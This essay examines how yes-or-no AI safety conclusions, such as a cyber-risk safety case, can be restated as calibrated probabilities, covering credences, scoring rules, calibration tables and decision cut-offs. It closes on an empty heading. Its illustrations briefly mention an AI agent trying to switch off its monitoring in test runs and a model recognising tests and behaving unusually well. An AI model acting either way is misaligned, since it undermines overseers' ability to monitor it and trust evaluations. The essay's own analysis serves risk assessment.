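# Expressing AI safety conclusions as calibrated probabilities

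## Safety conclusions, probabilities and calibration

Developers of advanced AI systems often state the result of a safety assessment as a claim that is either true or false, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." This example comes from an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to help people carry out cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that hardly anyone who signs such a statement is certain of it, so an executive deciding whether to release the system will ask how sure the assessors are. The natural answer is a number, such as 95%, but people who work on AI risk disagree about what such numbers mean and how far to trust them.

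A safety conclusion is a yes-or-no statement about whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is usually the main claim of a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six UK industries use safety cases and explains how AI developers could write them. The developer makes the case and an evaluator, such as a regulator, assesses it. In one cyber example, the conclusion rests on two narrower claims: that the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Clymer and colleagues include a probability in their definition of a safety case, which must show that the chance of the system causing a catastrophe while deployed is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

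A probability can be part of a claim, or it can describe how confident someone is in the argument for the claim. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who announces that tomorrow will be sunny. If one in twenty of her past announcements was wrong, and her past is a fair guide to her future, listeners can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes her methods and her record. That confidence would still matter if she had announced a probability of sun instead. A developer can gain confidence in a safety claim by making the claim weaker. Few arguments could support "no cyber risk at all" with much confidence, but a percentage limit on the chance of harm above a stated size is easier to defend.

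### Credences, forecasts and frequencies

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. An evaluator who is fairly sure from the test results that a system is safe might have a credence of 0.9 in that conclusion. A colleague who has read the same results might have a credence of 0.7 without either of them having made an arithmetic mistake.

A forecast is a credence in an event that someone can later judge to have happened or not. "The system will pose unacceptable cyber risk" does not qualify, because two people could watch the same year of deployment and still disagree about what was unacceptable. A better candidate is "By 31 December 2027, an attack in which the attacker used this system will cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to a published government estimate." The written rules for deciding whether the event happened are called resolution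 criteria. The definitions in Clymer and colleagues show how much these rules must cover. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a specified severity, for example billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and they limit the claim to a deployment window, the period during which the system operates. An AI system causes the catastrophe if it would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. A calendar and a damage estimate can settle the first two points. The causal test is harder to settle because it depends on what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system, which people could still dispute even with a complete record of events.

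A frequency is a different kind of quantity. If testers run an AI agent 1,000 times on the same task and it tries to switch off its monitoring in 12 runs, the observed frequency is 1.2%. The long-run frequency is the proportion they would approach if they kept running the task under the same conditions, and it can change if the conditions do. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Experts who know that figure still do not know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to a model's advice.

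A base rate is how often an event has happened in a comparison group of past cases, called the reference class. If 2 of a developer's last 20 releases led to a serious case of misuse within a year, the base rate for the next release is 10%. But the data can't determine which reference class is right. An analyst could just as well count every large developer's releases, which might give 4%, or only the models that can write working attack code, which might give 30%.

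The choice of reference class matters more for some subjects than for others. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor begin with car insurance, where the choice of past data might change an estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and conclude that no usable class exists. They grant that this is a matter of degree. Cyber misuse is much closer to car insurance than extinction is because, as Lohn points out, intrusions are common enough for people to collect statistics on them.

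### Probabilities of events that happen once

A developer releases a particular system only once. Whether "5%" means anything for a one-time event depends on how one interprets probability.

Frequentists identify probability with relative frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, which lands heads with a frequency of 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Catastrophe likewise has a frequency of 0 or 1 in a single deployment, never 5%. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through infinite sequences of trials, wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". A frequentist can still assign 5% to a class of deployments, but then has to choose the class, which raises the previous difficulty again.

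Von Mises's definition also rules out probabilities for a group of a million people, because the group is still finite. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, no probability statement about the actual world would be meaningful. Someone who rejects numbers for AI risk on these grounds would have to reject insurers' tables too, which presumably few critics want to do.

For a Bayesian, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief, so one-off events raise no special problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied credences to betting. A person's credence in an event is 0.05 if she would buy or sell, at a price of 0.05 units, a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. She only has to regard the price as fair, not place the bet. This matters for catastrophes, because a bet that the world will end could not be paid out if it won.

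Someone with a credence of 0.9 that a deployment is safe and 0.2 that it is unsafe would pay 0.9 for a bet that returns 1 if it is safe, and 0.2 for a bet that returns 1 if it is unsafe. She would spend 1.1 in total and collect exactly 1 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a package of bets a Dutch book, and argue from it that rational credences must obey the rules of probability. Under a further rule, called conditioning, a person who becomes certain of some evidence should set her new credence in a statement equal to her old credence in that statement given the evidence.

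This gives one-off probabilities a meaning but constrains them little. One evaluator can have a credence of 0.999 that a system is safe and another 0.001, and both can be perfectly coherent. Ramsey wanted more than coherence. He imagined someone who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, and asked what credence in that conclusion would be best for that person. His answer was the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. Ramsey thus uses frequency to test the habit that produces beliefs, and a frequentist need not object to that. One outcome cannot show whether a single forecast of 5% was right, but anyone can count how often events happened when the same person or method gave them a probability of 5%.

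Lohn also worries that a credence can be meaningful and still mislead. He imagines a six-sided die of which a person has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of a star, she might reasonably answer 1/3, going by the sides she has seen. But she has positive evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the first figure (1/6) Belief and the second (4/6) Plausibility. The gap between them comes from ignorance, and would disappear if she knew all six sides. He thinks ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk. A credence of 0.25 in extinction by 2100 could come from an expert with strong evidence on both sides, or from one who has almost no evidence and weighs it three to one against extinction.

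A Bayesian can reply that anyone who must act today has to act on some number, and that 0.25 is the right one for both experts. That seems correct for a choice between releasing a system and withholding it. But a regulator who could also pay for six months of further tests would want to know which expert gave the estimate.

### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now carries his name. For a yes-or-no event it is

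(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not.

Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance that, within six months of a model's release, outsiders will publish a reliable way around its safeguards. If nobody does, her Brier score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and her logarithmic penalty is −ln(0.9), about 0.105. If somebody does, they are (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and −ln(0.1), about 2.303. A colleague who answers 50% gets 0.25 and 0.693 either way.

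Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true credence. An evaluator whose credence is 10% expects a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 if she reports it honestly. She would expect a worse score if she reported 0% to sound reassuring (0.10) or 30% to sound careful (0.13).

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they penalize extreme forecasts. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Someone who states 0% for an event that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, and AI as Normal Technology points out that no later success can bring the average back down. The forecasting website Metaculus adopted the logarithmic score for this reason. Under this rule, the safety conclusion "poses no risk", taken literally as a 0% probability of harm, would incur an infinite penalty if harm occurred.

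### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happen. To check calibration, one groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how many of the events in each group happened. The invented figures below are for a forecaster who has answered 200 yes-or-no questions about AI.

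| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Her low probabilities match the record. Her high ones do not: when she is 95% sure she is right four times in five, so a reader who knew her record would mark those forecasts down. The 50% row is no cause for concern, since 22 events where one expects 20 is well within luck. The bottom row has few forecasts in it, but four misses where she implied one is harder to put down to chance. (For forecasts of 0.1%, a row would need about a thousand entries before one expected a single event, which is why rare catastrophes are so awkward to check.)

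Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In this set, 85 of the 200 events happened (42.5%), so someone who answered 42.5% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which events to worry about. His forecasts would lack resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate cases that turn out differently (unrelated to resolution criteria). The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. His average would be about 0.244 and hers about 0.173, so she does clearly better despite her overconfidence.

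### What "p(doom)" leaves open

The best-known number in discussions of AI risk is "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Public figures have given values from near zero to near certainty, but King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objects that these are answers to different questions. Some people mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five or ten years, others within 80 to 200. Some mean the chance that everyone dies soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what human minds can do, while others make the probability conditional on superintelligence, an AI far beyond human minds. King lists about ten further readings. "Doom" can also mean either extinction or a future that people survive but would not want. Nor does the term specify what people do to reduce the risk. One commenter on King's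 post observed that the probability might be much lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts.

These gaps can change a person's number even when her beliefs stay the same. Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, that it would then bring a 20% chance of extinction by that date, and that AI poses no such danger otherwise. She can honestly give her p(doom) as 20% if she assumes AGI arrives by 2100, or as 10% if she doesn't. King advises dropping the term "p(doom)" and describing the particular event instead, at least when talking to people who understand probability. People would still disagree about AI risk, but it would be clearer how much they disagree.

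The cyber conclusion has the same gaps on a smaller scale. It doesn't specify what level of harm is "unacceptable", or what period and safeguards "deploying" covers. Anyone who restates the conclusion as a percentage has to fill these gaps, and a reader can then ask where the number came from, how anyone could check it, and whether it still means what the original conclusion meant.

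## What is kept and lost when a yes-or-no conclusion becomes a probability

Suppose an evaluator has tested a new AI model and signed the conclusion "This model cannot meaningfully help with a major cyberattack." Her manager asks for a probability instead. She first has to decide what would make the conclusion false, and the probability depends on what she decides.

### Converting one conclusion

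The evaluator first defines the harm. A "major" cyberattack could be one that costs a lot of money, kills people or shuts down hospitals. Barrett and colleagues sketch part of a safety case for a similar cyber claim, and note that a critic could object that the case considers only monetary harm. The evaluator still chooses money, because it is the easiest to count, and sets the size at $1 billion.

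Next, she chooses the year after release as the period. She also needs a time window for adding up the damage from any one attack. The sketch uses seven days, the longest it allows for detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI system offline. But the damage from a slow theft of data might not pass $1 billion until the sixth month, so she counts all losses within the year.

The probability also depends on the deployment conditions. Customers might use the model through the developer's own service, with its safeguards on, or thieves might copy the model and run it without any. The original "cannot" seems to cover both cases, but the probability differs greatly between them. She assumes the model is used through the developer's own service.

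"Meaningfully help" implies a comparison with what attackers could do without this model, using a search engine, last year's models or a competitor's current one. If the competitor's model is just as good at hacking, this one adds little. Finally, someone has to judge the outcome, and attackers rarely publish their methods, so she picks a panel of three incident investigators with access to the developer's usage logs.

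Even after all this, she could reasonably write down several forecasts. The credences in the table are invented, but one person could hold all of them at once.

| Forecast | Credence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Damage: within a year, an attacker who used the model causes losses above $1 billion | 2% | Whether the attack would have succeeded anyway |
| Causation: the same, and the panel judges that the attack was unlikely without the model | 0.5% | Attacks that nobody traces to the model |
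| Comparison: within a year, any attack by anyone causes losses above $1 billion | 6% if the developer releases the model, 5.5% if not | Which attacks involved the model |
| Laboratory: in a trial, security professionals with the model complete at least 20% more attack tasks than a group with only a search engine | 35% | Whether anyone will attack, and whether safeguards would stop them |

A newspaper could report her view as 0.5% or as 35% without misquoting her. The comparison forecast is the most useful for deciding whether to release the model, because it shows what the release would change. But the developer will either release the model or not, so nobody can check both halves of the forecast.

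The laboratory forecast stays closest to the original wording because "cannot" describes an ability, while the other three forecasts describe events. One would expect a year without a costly attack if the model is useless to attackers, but also if it is dangerous and no serious attacker tries it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish an inability argument, that a system lacks the ability to cause harm, from a control argument, that it has the ability but the developer prevents the harm. The damage forecast could be 2% in either case, but if somebody later removes the safeguards, only the inability argument would still hold.

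### The chance of harm and the chance of a bad argument

Suppose the developer now builds a safety case for the numerical claim that the chance of losses above $1 billion in the first year is at most 1%. The evaluator might be 90% confident that the argument for this claim is sound. Barrett and colleagues treat the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of both the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument. They also mention an indirect route, used for cars and aircraft software, in which engineers show that they followed a standard that defines the relevant probabilities. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI systems.

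Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two levels. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The developer's 1% is P(X | A), and the evaluator's 90% is P(A). She needs one more number, which the developer's documents probably don't contain: the chance of harm if the argument is unsound. If she puts that at 20%, the overall risk is

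0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.009 + 0.020 = 0.029

or 2.9%. (Strictly it is at most 2.9%, since the claim was "at most 1%".) More than two thirds of the risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that the argument is unsound.

Quoting the 1% alone would be a mistake because it ignores the chance that the argument fails. Multiplying 99% by 90% to conclude that the system is 89.1% likely to be safe would also be a mistake, because it treats harm as certain whenever the argument fails, when in fact the system might still be safe. For example, the developer might be wrong about why attackers can't use the model, but attackers might ignore it anyway.

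Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in much smaller risks. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The formula gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

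A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of retractions in biomedical journals that found a raw rate of about 6 in 100,000 papers. Using a statistical model, the study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Flawed papers can also go unretracted. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting P(A) into the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted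 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

Small chances of error also add up. According to one analysis, the chance that a particle collider in the United States would turn the Earth into "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the estimated risk.

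A flaw in an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it. People often give larger probabilities for AI, so the correction can go in either direction. If a pessimistic argument yields 40%, and the evaluator would say 20% without it, her doubts about the argument should lower her estimate.

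No one can remove the doubt completely, since every argument might be flawed, but a second, independent argument reduces it. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also argued that dangerous long-lived ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Adding an independent argument is much better than pushing a single estimate ever lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of these physicists spoke in a lecture of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and points out that a number that small is much more likely to be wrong than to describe the real danger.

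Nobody has good data for P(X | not A), which is the formula's weak point. Ord and colleagues therefore work backwards from an acceptable level of harm. At the time, destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low. The figure of 1,000 deaths is an illustration, and physicists could not have derived the correct number from physics.

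### Should an evaluator say "safe" at all?

Deciding how many expected deaths to tolerate is a moral judgement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make judgements of this kind whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and whether they had consciously asked the question in that form.

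Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. The probability that the batch is free of active virus could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. Whether a scientist then declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable, she will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey thought she should tell both the doctor and the vet the probability and let them decide. Similarly, a bank might want a model for its own programmers while the developer considers letting anyone download it, and a single verdict of "safe" may not suit both uses.

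Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so she still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that she need not accept that hypothesis either. The philosopher Heather Douglas later objected that this leads to an endless regress, in which every probability needs its own probability. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks a vicious regress is unlikely, and for credences he seems to be right. An evaluator can report how confident she is without first settling how confident she is about that confidence. Jeffrey thought his view faced serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, and it does not resemble ordinary science, whose textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities.

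Douglas's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that values can affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes her example of experiments exposing rats to dioxin. Pathologists classified tissue samples as cancerous or benign, and they often disagreed. Counting every borderline sample as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and favours strict regulation, while counting them all as benign favours the industry. Henschen replies that researchers can calculate the result both ways and report the range. An AI evaluator could do the same with transcripts in which a model writes half of a working attack, reporting, for example, a success rate of 2% if they don't count as help and 5% if they do.

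A range does not help with the choices in the conversion example, though, where someone decided to count money and set the bar at $1 billion. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. A talk at the AAP (2026), a philosophy conference in Australia, made a similar point about climate assessments, where scientists help to choose which policies, circumstances and outcomes anyone considers.

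Others still defend Jeffrey's side. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by wording their findings carefully and making uncertainties explicit. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, renews Jeffrey's reply using theories of rational belief. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, think that social values would make matters worse, because they invite wishful thinking and people have no shared way to settle disagreements about them. The philosopher Isaac Levi had suggested that a profession's conventions, such as the 5% level for statistical significance, can spare individual scientists the value judgement. Such conventions would help less in AI, where Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence.

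Jeffrey's advice to report a probability instead of a verdict seems right for the last step. A probability is useful to people with different things at stake, who can't all use the same verdict. But by then the evaluator has already made value judgements in choosing which event to forecast, and she should state them alongside the probability.

### Where the cut-off comes from

Jeffrey's rule for making a choice is to compare expected values. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if no major attack follows and a loss L if one does, and that withholding it brings neither. If the probability of a major attack is p, release has the higher expected value when

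(1 − p)B > pL

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L)

With a benefit of $100 million and a loss of $1 billion, the cut-off is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The 2.9% risk calculated earlier is well below that, so the developer should release the model. If an attack would cost $5 billion, the cut-off falls to 100/5,100, or about 2%, and the developer should withhold the model. The 1% risk in the developer's own claim is still below this cut-off, so allowing for the chance that the argument is bad reverses the decision here.

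The model and the evidence are the same in both cases. The cut-off also depends on whose losses count. A developer that expects to pay only $200 million of the damage, and counts only its own losses, gets a cut-off of 33%. How much weight to give other people's losses, and how to compare deaths with money, are moral questions that nobody can answer by testing the model.

The formula also shows why larger harms make smaller probabilities matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this principle to AI by comparing it with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had warned of disaster. It argues that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny, in reply to the worry that the principle would let anyone block any project by alleging a big enough catastrophe. A lack of precise statistics is no excuse for ignoring rough expert probabilities, because doing nothing is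 also a choice with risks.

Even the rule of comparing expected values is optional. Someone who wants above all else to avoid the worst possible outcome would withhold the model whenever p is above zero, whether p is 2.9% or 0.001%. Jeffrey thought this much too pessimistic as a general policy, but accepted that extreme caution is sometimes appropriate.

"Unacceptable risk" combines a factual claim with a judgement about how much risk to tolerate. Philosophers call such terms "thick", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "dangerous technology" as an example. John Dupré argues that translating them into neutral language always loses something, because they reflect human interests. If the developer replaces "does not pose unacceptable risk" with "2.9%", readers learn more about the risk, but they no longer learn whether the developer thinks it is too high. The developer can fix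 this by also publishing its cut-off, such as the 0.1% limit on the chance of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues use as an example.

### Believing each claim but not all of them

The Lockean thesis is the common view that to believe something is just to have a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is 95%, an evaluator who is 97% sure that a model can't write working ransomware believes that it can't.

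It is unclear where to put the threshold, but one answer is that it should depend on the stakes. Under the release rule above, the evaluator should act as if the model is safe only if her credence in its safety exceeds L/(B + L). This threshold is 91% when an attack would cost $1 billion and 98% when it would cost $5 billion. Some epistemologists go further and say that what a person knows can depend on what is at stake for her. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject that idea for science because they think deciding whether the evidence is sufficient is separate from deciding what to do.

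Any threshold below certainty causes trouble when there are many claims. In the preface paradox, a historian has checked every statement in her long book and believes each one, yet she apologizes in the preface for the errors that surely remain. Both attitudes seem sensible, but her beliefs can't all be true.

A safety report can have the same problem. Suppose it makes twenty independent claims, each ruling out one way for the model to cause harm, and the evaluator is 99% sure of each. With a threshold of 95%, she believes each claim. But the probability that all twenty are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so she does not believe that the model is safe in all twenty respects, even though this follows from claims she believes. If the claims are not independent, the probability could be as low as 80% (if no two can be false together) or as high as 99% (if one false claim means they are all false).

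A reader who sees twenty ticks followed by the word "safe" cannot know that there is an 18% chance that at least one tick is wrong. One step in Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues apply to their cyber example, can hide doubt in the same way. When the evidence for a basic claim is weighty enough, assessors treat the claim as true and reason from there by ordinary logic. To compensate, they collect the remaining doubts in a separate stage and judge whether these are tolerable. Keeping the probabilities also shows how confident assessors must be in each part of a long argument. Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each of only seven components to reach 95% overall.

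Some philosophers respond to the paradox by denying that a person who believes each of several claims has to believe all of them together. Others would give up yes-or-no beliefs and keep only credences, which is close to Jeffrey's advice to scientists. For a safety report, keeping the credences seems better, because a developer has to decide whether to release the model as a whole.

### The evidence behind the number

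Lohn's two experts both put the probability of extinction at 0.25, but one had far more evidence than the other. In *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, Keynes called the amount of evidence behind an argument its "weight". He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that Keynes later warned readers he did not mean "very improbable" by "very uncertain".

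Suppose two evaluators each say that the next attempt to get around a model's safeguards has a 3% chance of success. One has seen 3 successes in 100 attempts, the other 30 in 1,000. Both then watch ten more attempts, and two succeed. If they base their estimates on the proportion of successes, the first evaluator's estimate rises to 4.5% (5 in 110) and the second's to 3.2% (32 in 1,010).

More evidence does not always make an estimate firmer. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence can reveal that people knew less than they thought. If the evaluators discovered that the model had recognized the thousand attempts as tests and behaved unusually well, they would have one more piece of evidence but much less reason to trust the results of those attempts.

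National-security analysts often say how confident they are in a judgement as well as how probable it is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision‐Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue that people in this field struggle to define "confidence", and that the term covers several things. They distinguish the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might change the estimate. These can vary independently. An evaluator might have an excellent trial of a model and still expect next month's trial to change her mind. Another might have only rumours about a foreign hacking group's plans and no prospect of learning more before she has to decide.

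The chance to get new information can be worth a lot of money. In the earlier case, with a benefit of $100 million, a possible loss of $5 billion and a 2.9% risk, the developer should withhold the model. The 2.9% combines a 90% chance that the argument is sound, in which case the risk is 1%, with a 10% chance that it isn't, in which case the risk is 20%. Outside reviewers might be able to find out for certain whether the argument is sound. If it is, the developer should release the model, for an expected gain of 0.99 × $100 million − 0.01 × $5 billion = $49 million. If it isn't, the developer should withhold the model and gain nothing. Since there is a 90% chance that the review will find the argument sound, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $44 million for it. If the 2.9% had instead come from a long record of similar releases, and no review could change it, a review would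 be worth nothing.

A probability doesn't show how much the developer's own tests contributed to it. Assurance 2.0 includes measures that compare a claim's probability before and after the evidence, the simplest being the difference between the two. An evaluator who was 94% sure that a model was safe before testing and 95% sure afterwards has learned very little from the tests, but she reports the same 95% as a colleague who started at 50%. If her initial opinion was wrong, the tests barely corrected it, so they won't have protected anyone from the mistake.

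### Forecasts that change what happens

A published forecast of harm from AI, unlike a forecast of rain, can affect the outcome it predicts, because developers, regulators and attackers may read it and act on it.

Suppose the chance of a major attack using a model is 20% if the developer does nothing and 2% if it strictly monitors users. The developer will introduce the monitoring only if an outside evaluator publishes a forecast of 10% or more. Any forecast she publishes will then be wrong, because a forecast of 10% or more lowers the chance to 2%, and a forecast below 10% leaves it at 20%.

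This happens because the developer's response is all or nothing. Suppose instead that the developer strengthens the monitoring gradually, cutting the risk by one percentage point for each point in the forecast. The chance of an attack is then 20% minus the forecast, so a forecast of 10% is correct. To find that number, though, the evaluator has to predict the developer's behaviour as well as the attackers'.

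Forecasts can also increase the risk they estimate. A regulator may stop watching a model after seeing a low probability, and criminals who had not thought of using the model may get the idea from a high one. The original conclusion is less exposed to these effects because what people publish about a model does not change whether it can help with an attack, although it might change whether anyone uses it for one.

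The evaluator can avoid most of the difficulty by publishing two conditional forecasts, 20% without the monitoring and 2% with it. Both remain correct whatever the developer decides. They are also more useful to the developer. If an attack would cost $5 billion, cutting its probability by 18 percentage points saves $900 million in expected losses, which the developer can compare with the cost of the monitoring.

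But only one of the two forecasts can be tested. If the developer introduces the monitoring and the year passes without an attack, the warning may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. An evaluator who had published only "20%" would get a Brier score of 0.04, worse than the 0.0004 of a colleague who had said 2%, even if her warning had led the developer to prevent an attack.

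## How calibration is measured, and why rare events make it hard

The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, but a poor score alone does not show which of them was weak, or whether the events were just hard to predict. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these causes, and his method is now standard for checking weather forecasts.

### Splitting the Brier score

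Murphy uses the same groups as a calibration table. Call the stated probability in a group p, the frequency with which the events in that group happened f, and the frequency over all the forecasts b. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the result as

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average of (f − p)², with each group weighted by its share of the forecasts.
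- Resolution is the average of (f − b)², weighted in the same way.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the events.

(Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", although a high value is bad.)

Suppose a regulator followed 100 newly released models for a year, and 5 of them caused an incident of a kind defined in advance. One forecaster had given every model a 5% chance of causing an incident. Another had given ten models a 40% chance and the other ninety a 1/90 chance. Four of the ten caused an incident, and so did one of the ninety. A third forecaster had given every model a 0% chance.

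| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every model | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 40% for ten models, 1/90 for ninety | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0339 |
| 0% for every model | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |

The forecaster who said 5% for every model and the one who said 40% for ten models and 1/90 for the other ninety are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster's numbers would help the regulator decide which models to watch. Watching those ten closely would cover four of the five incidents. The forecaster who said 0% for every model missed all five, yet had a Brier score only 0.0025 worse than the forecaster who said 5%, because the score differs little between small probabilities.

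Cruder measures do even worse with rare events. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct, counting forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" together (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Since tornadoes are rare, someone who never predicted one would also have done very well, just as someone who declares all 100 models safe is right 95% of the time.

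The split also depends on how one groups the forecasts. If a forecaster never uses the same number twice, each group contains a single forecast and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Her resolution then looks perfect and her calibration error equals her whole Brier score, whatever her skill. According to *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, psychologists avoid this by sorting forecasts into ten bins of equal width and comparing the frequency in each bin with the bin's midpoint. This works badly for rare events because the lowest bin runs from 0 to 10%. Forecasts of 0.01% and 9% end up together, and someone who correctly says 0.1% every time looks miscalibrated because the midpoint is 5%.

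Narrower bins would help, but they need many forecasts. Suppose an evaluator has assigned a 1% probability to each of 100 independent events. If 1% is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true figure is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. A record with no events therefore fits both figures fairly well.

Resolution can also overstate a forecaster's skill when the base rate is changing. Siegert used a related score for quantities to examine 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had a clear trend. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 kelvin compared with the long-run average, but only 0.043 kelvin compared with a simple prediction from the previous year's temperature. Similarly, someone who had noticed only that AI incidents were becoming more common would beat a forecast that assumes a constant rate, so a fair comparison would use a forecast that already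 includes the trend.

### Calibration without knowledge

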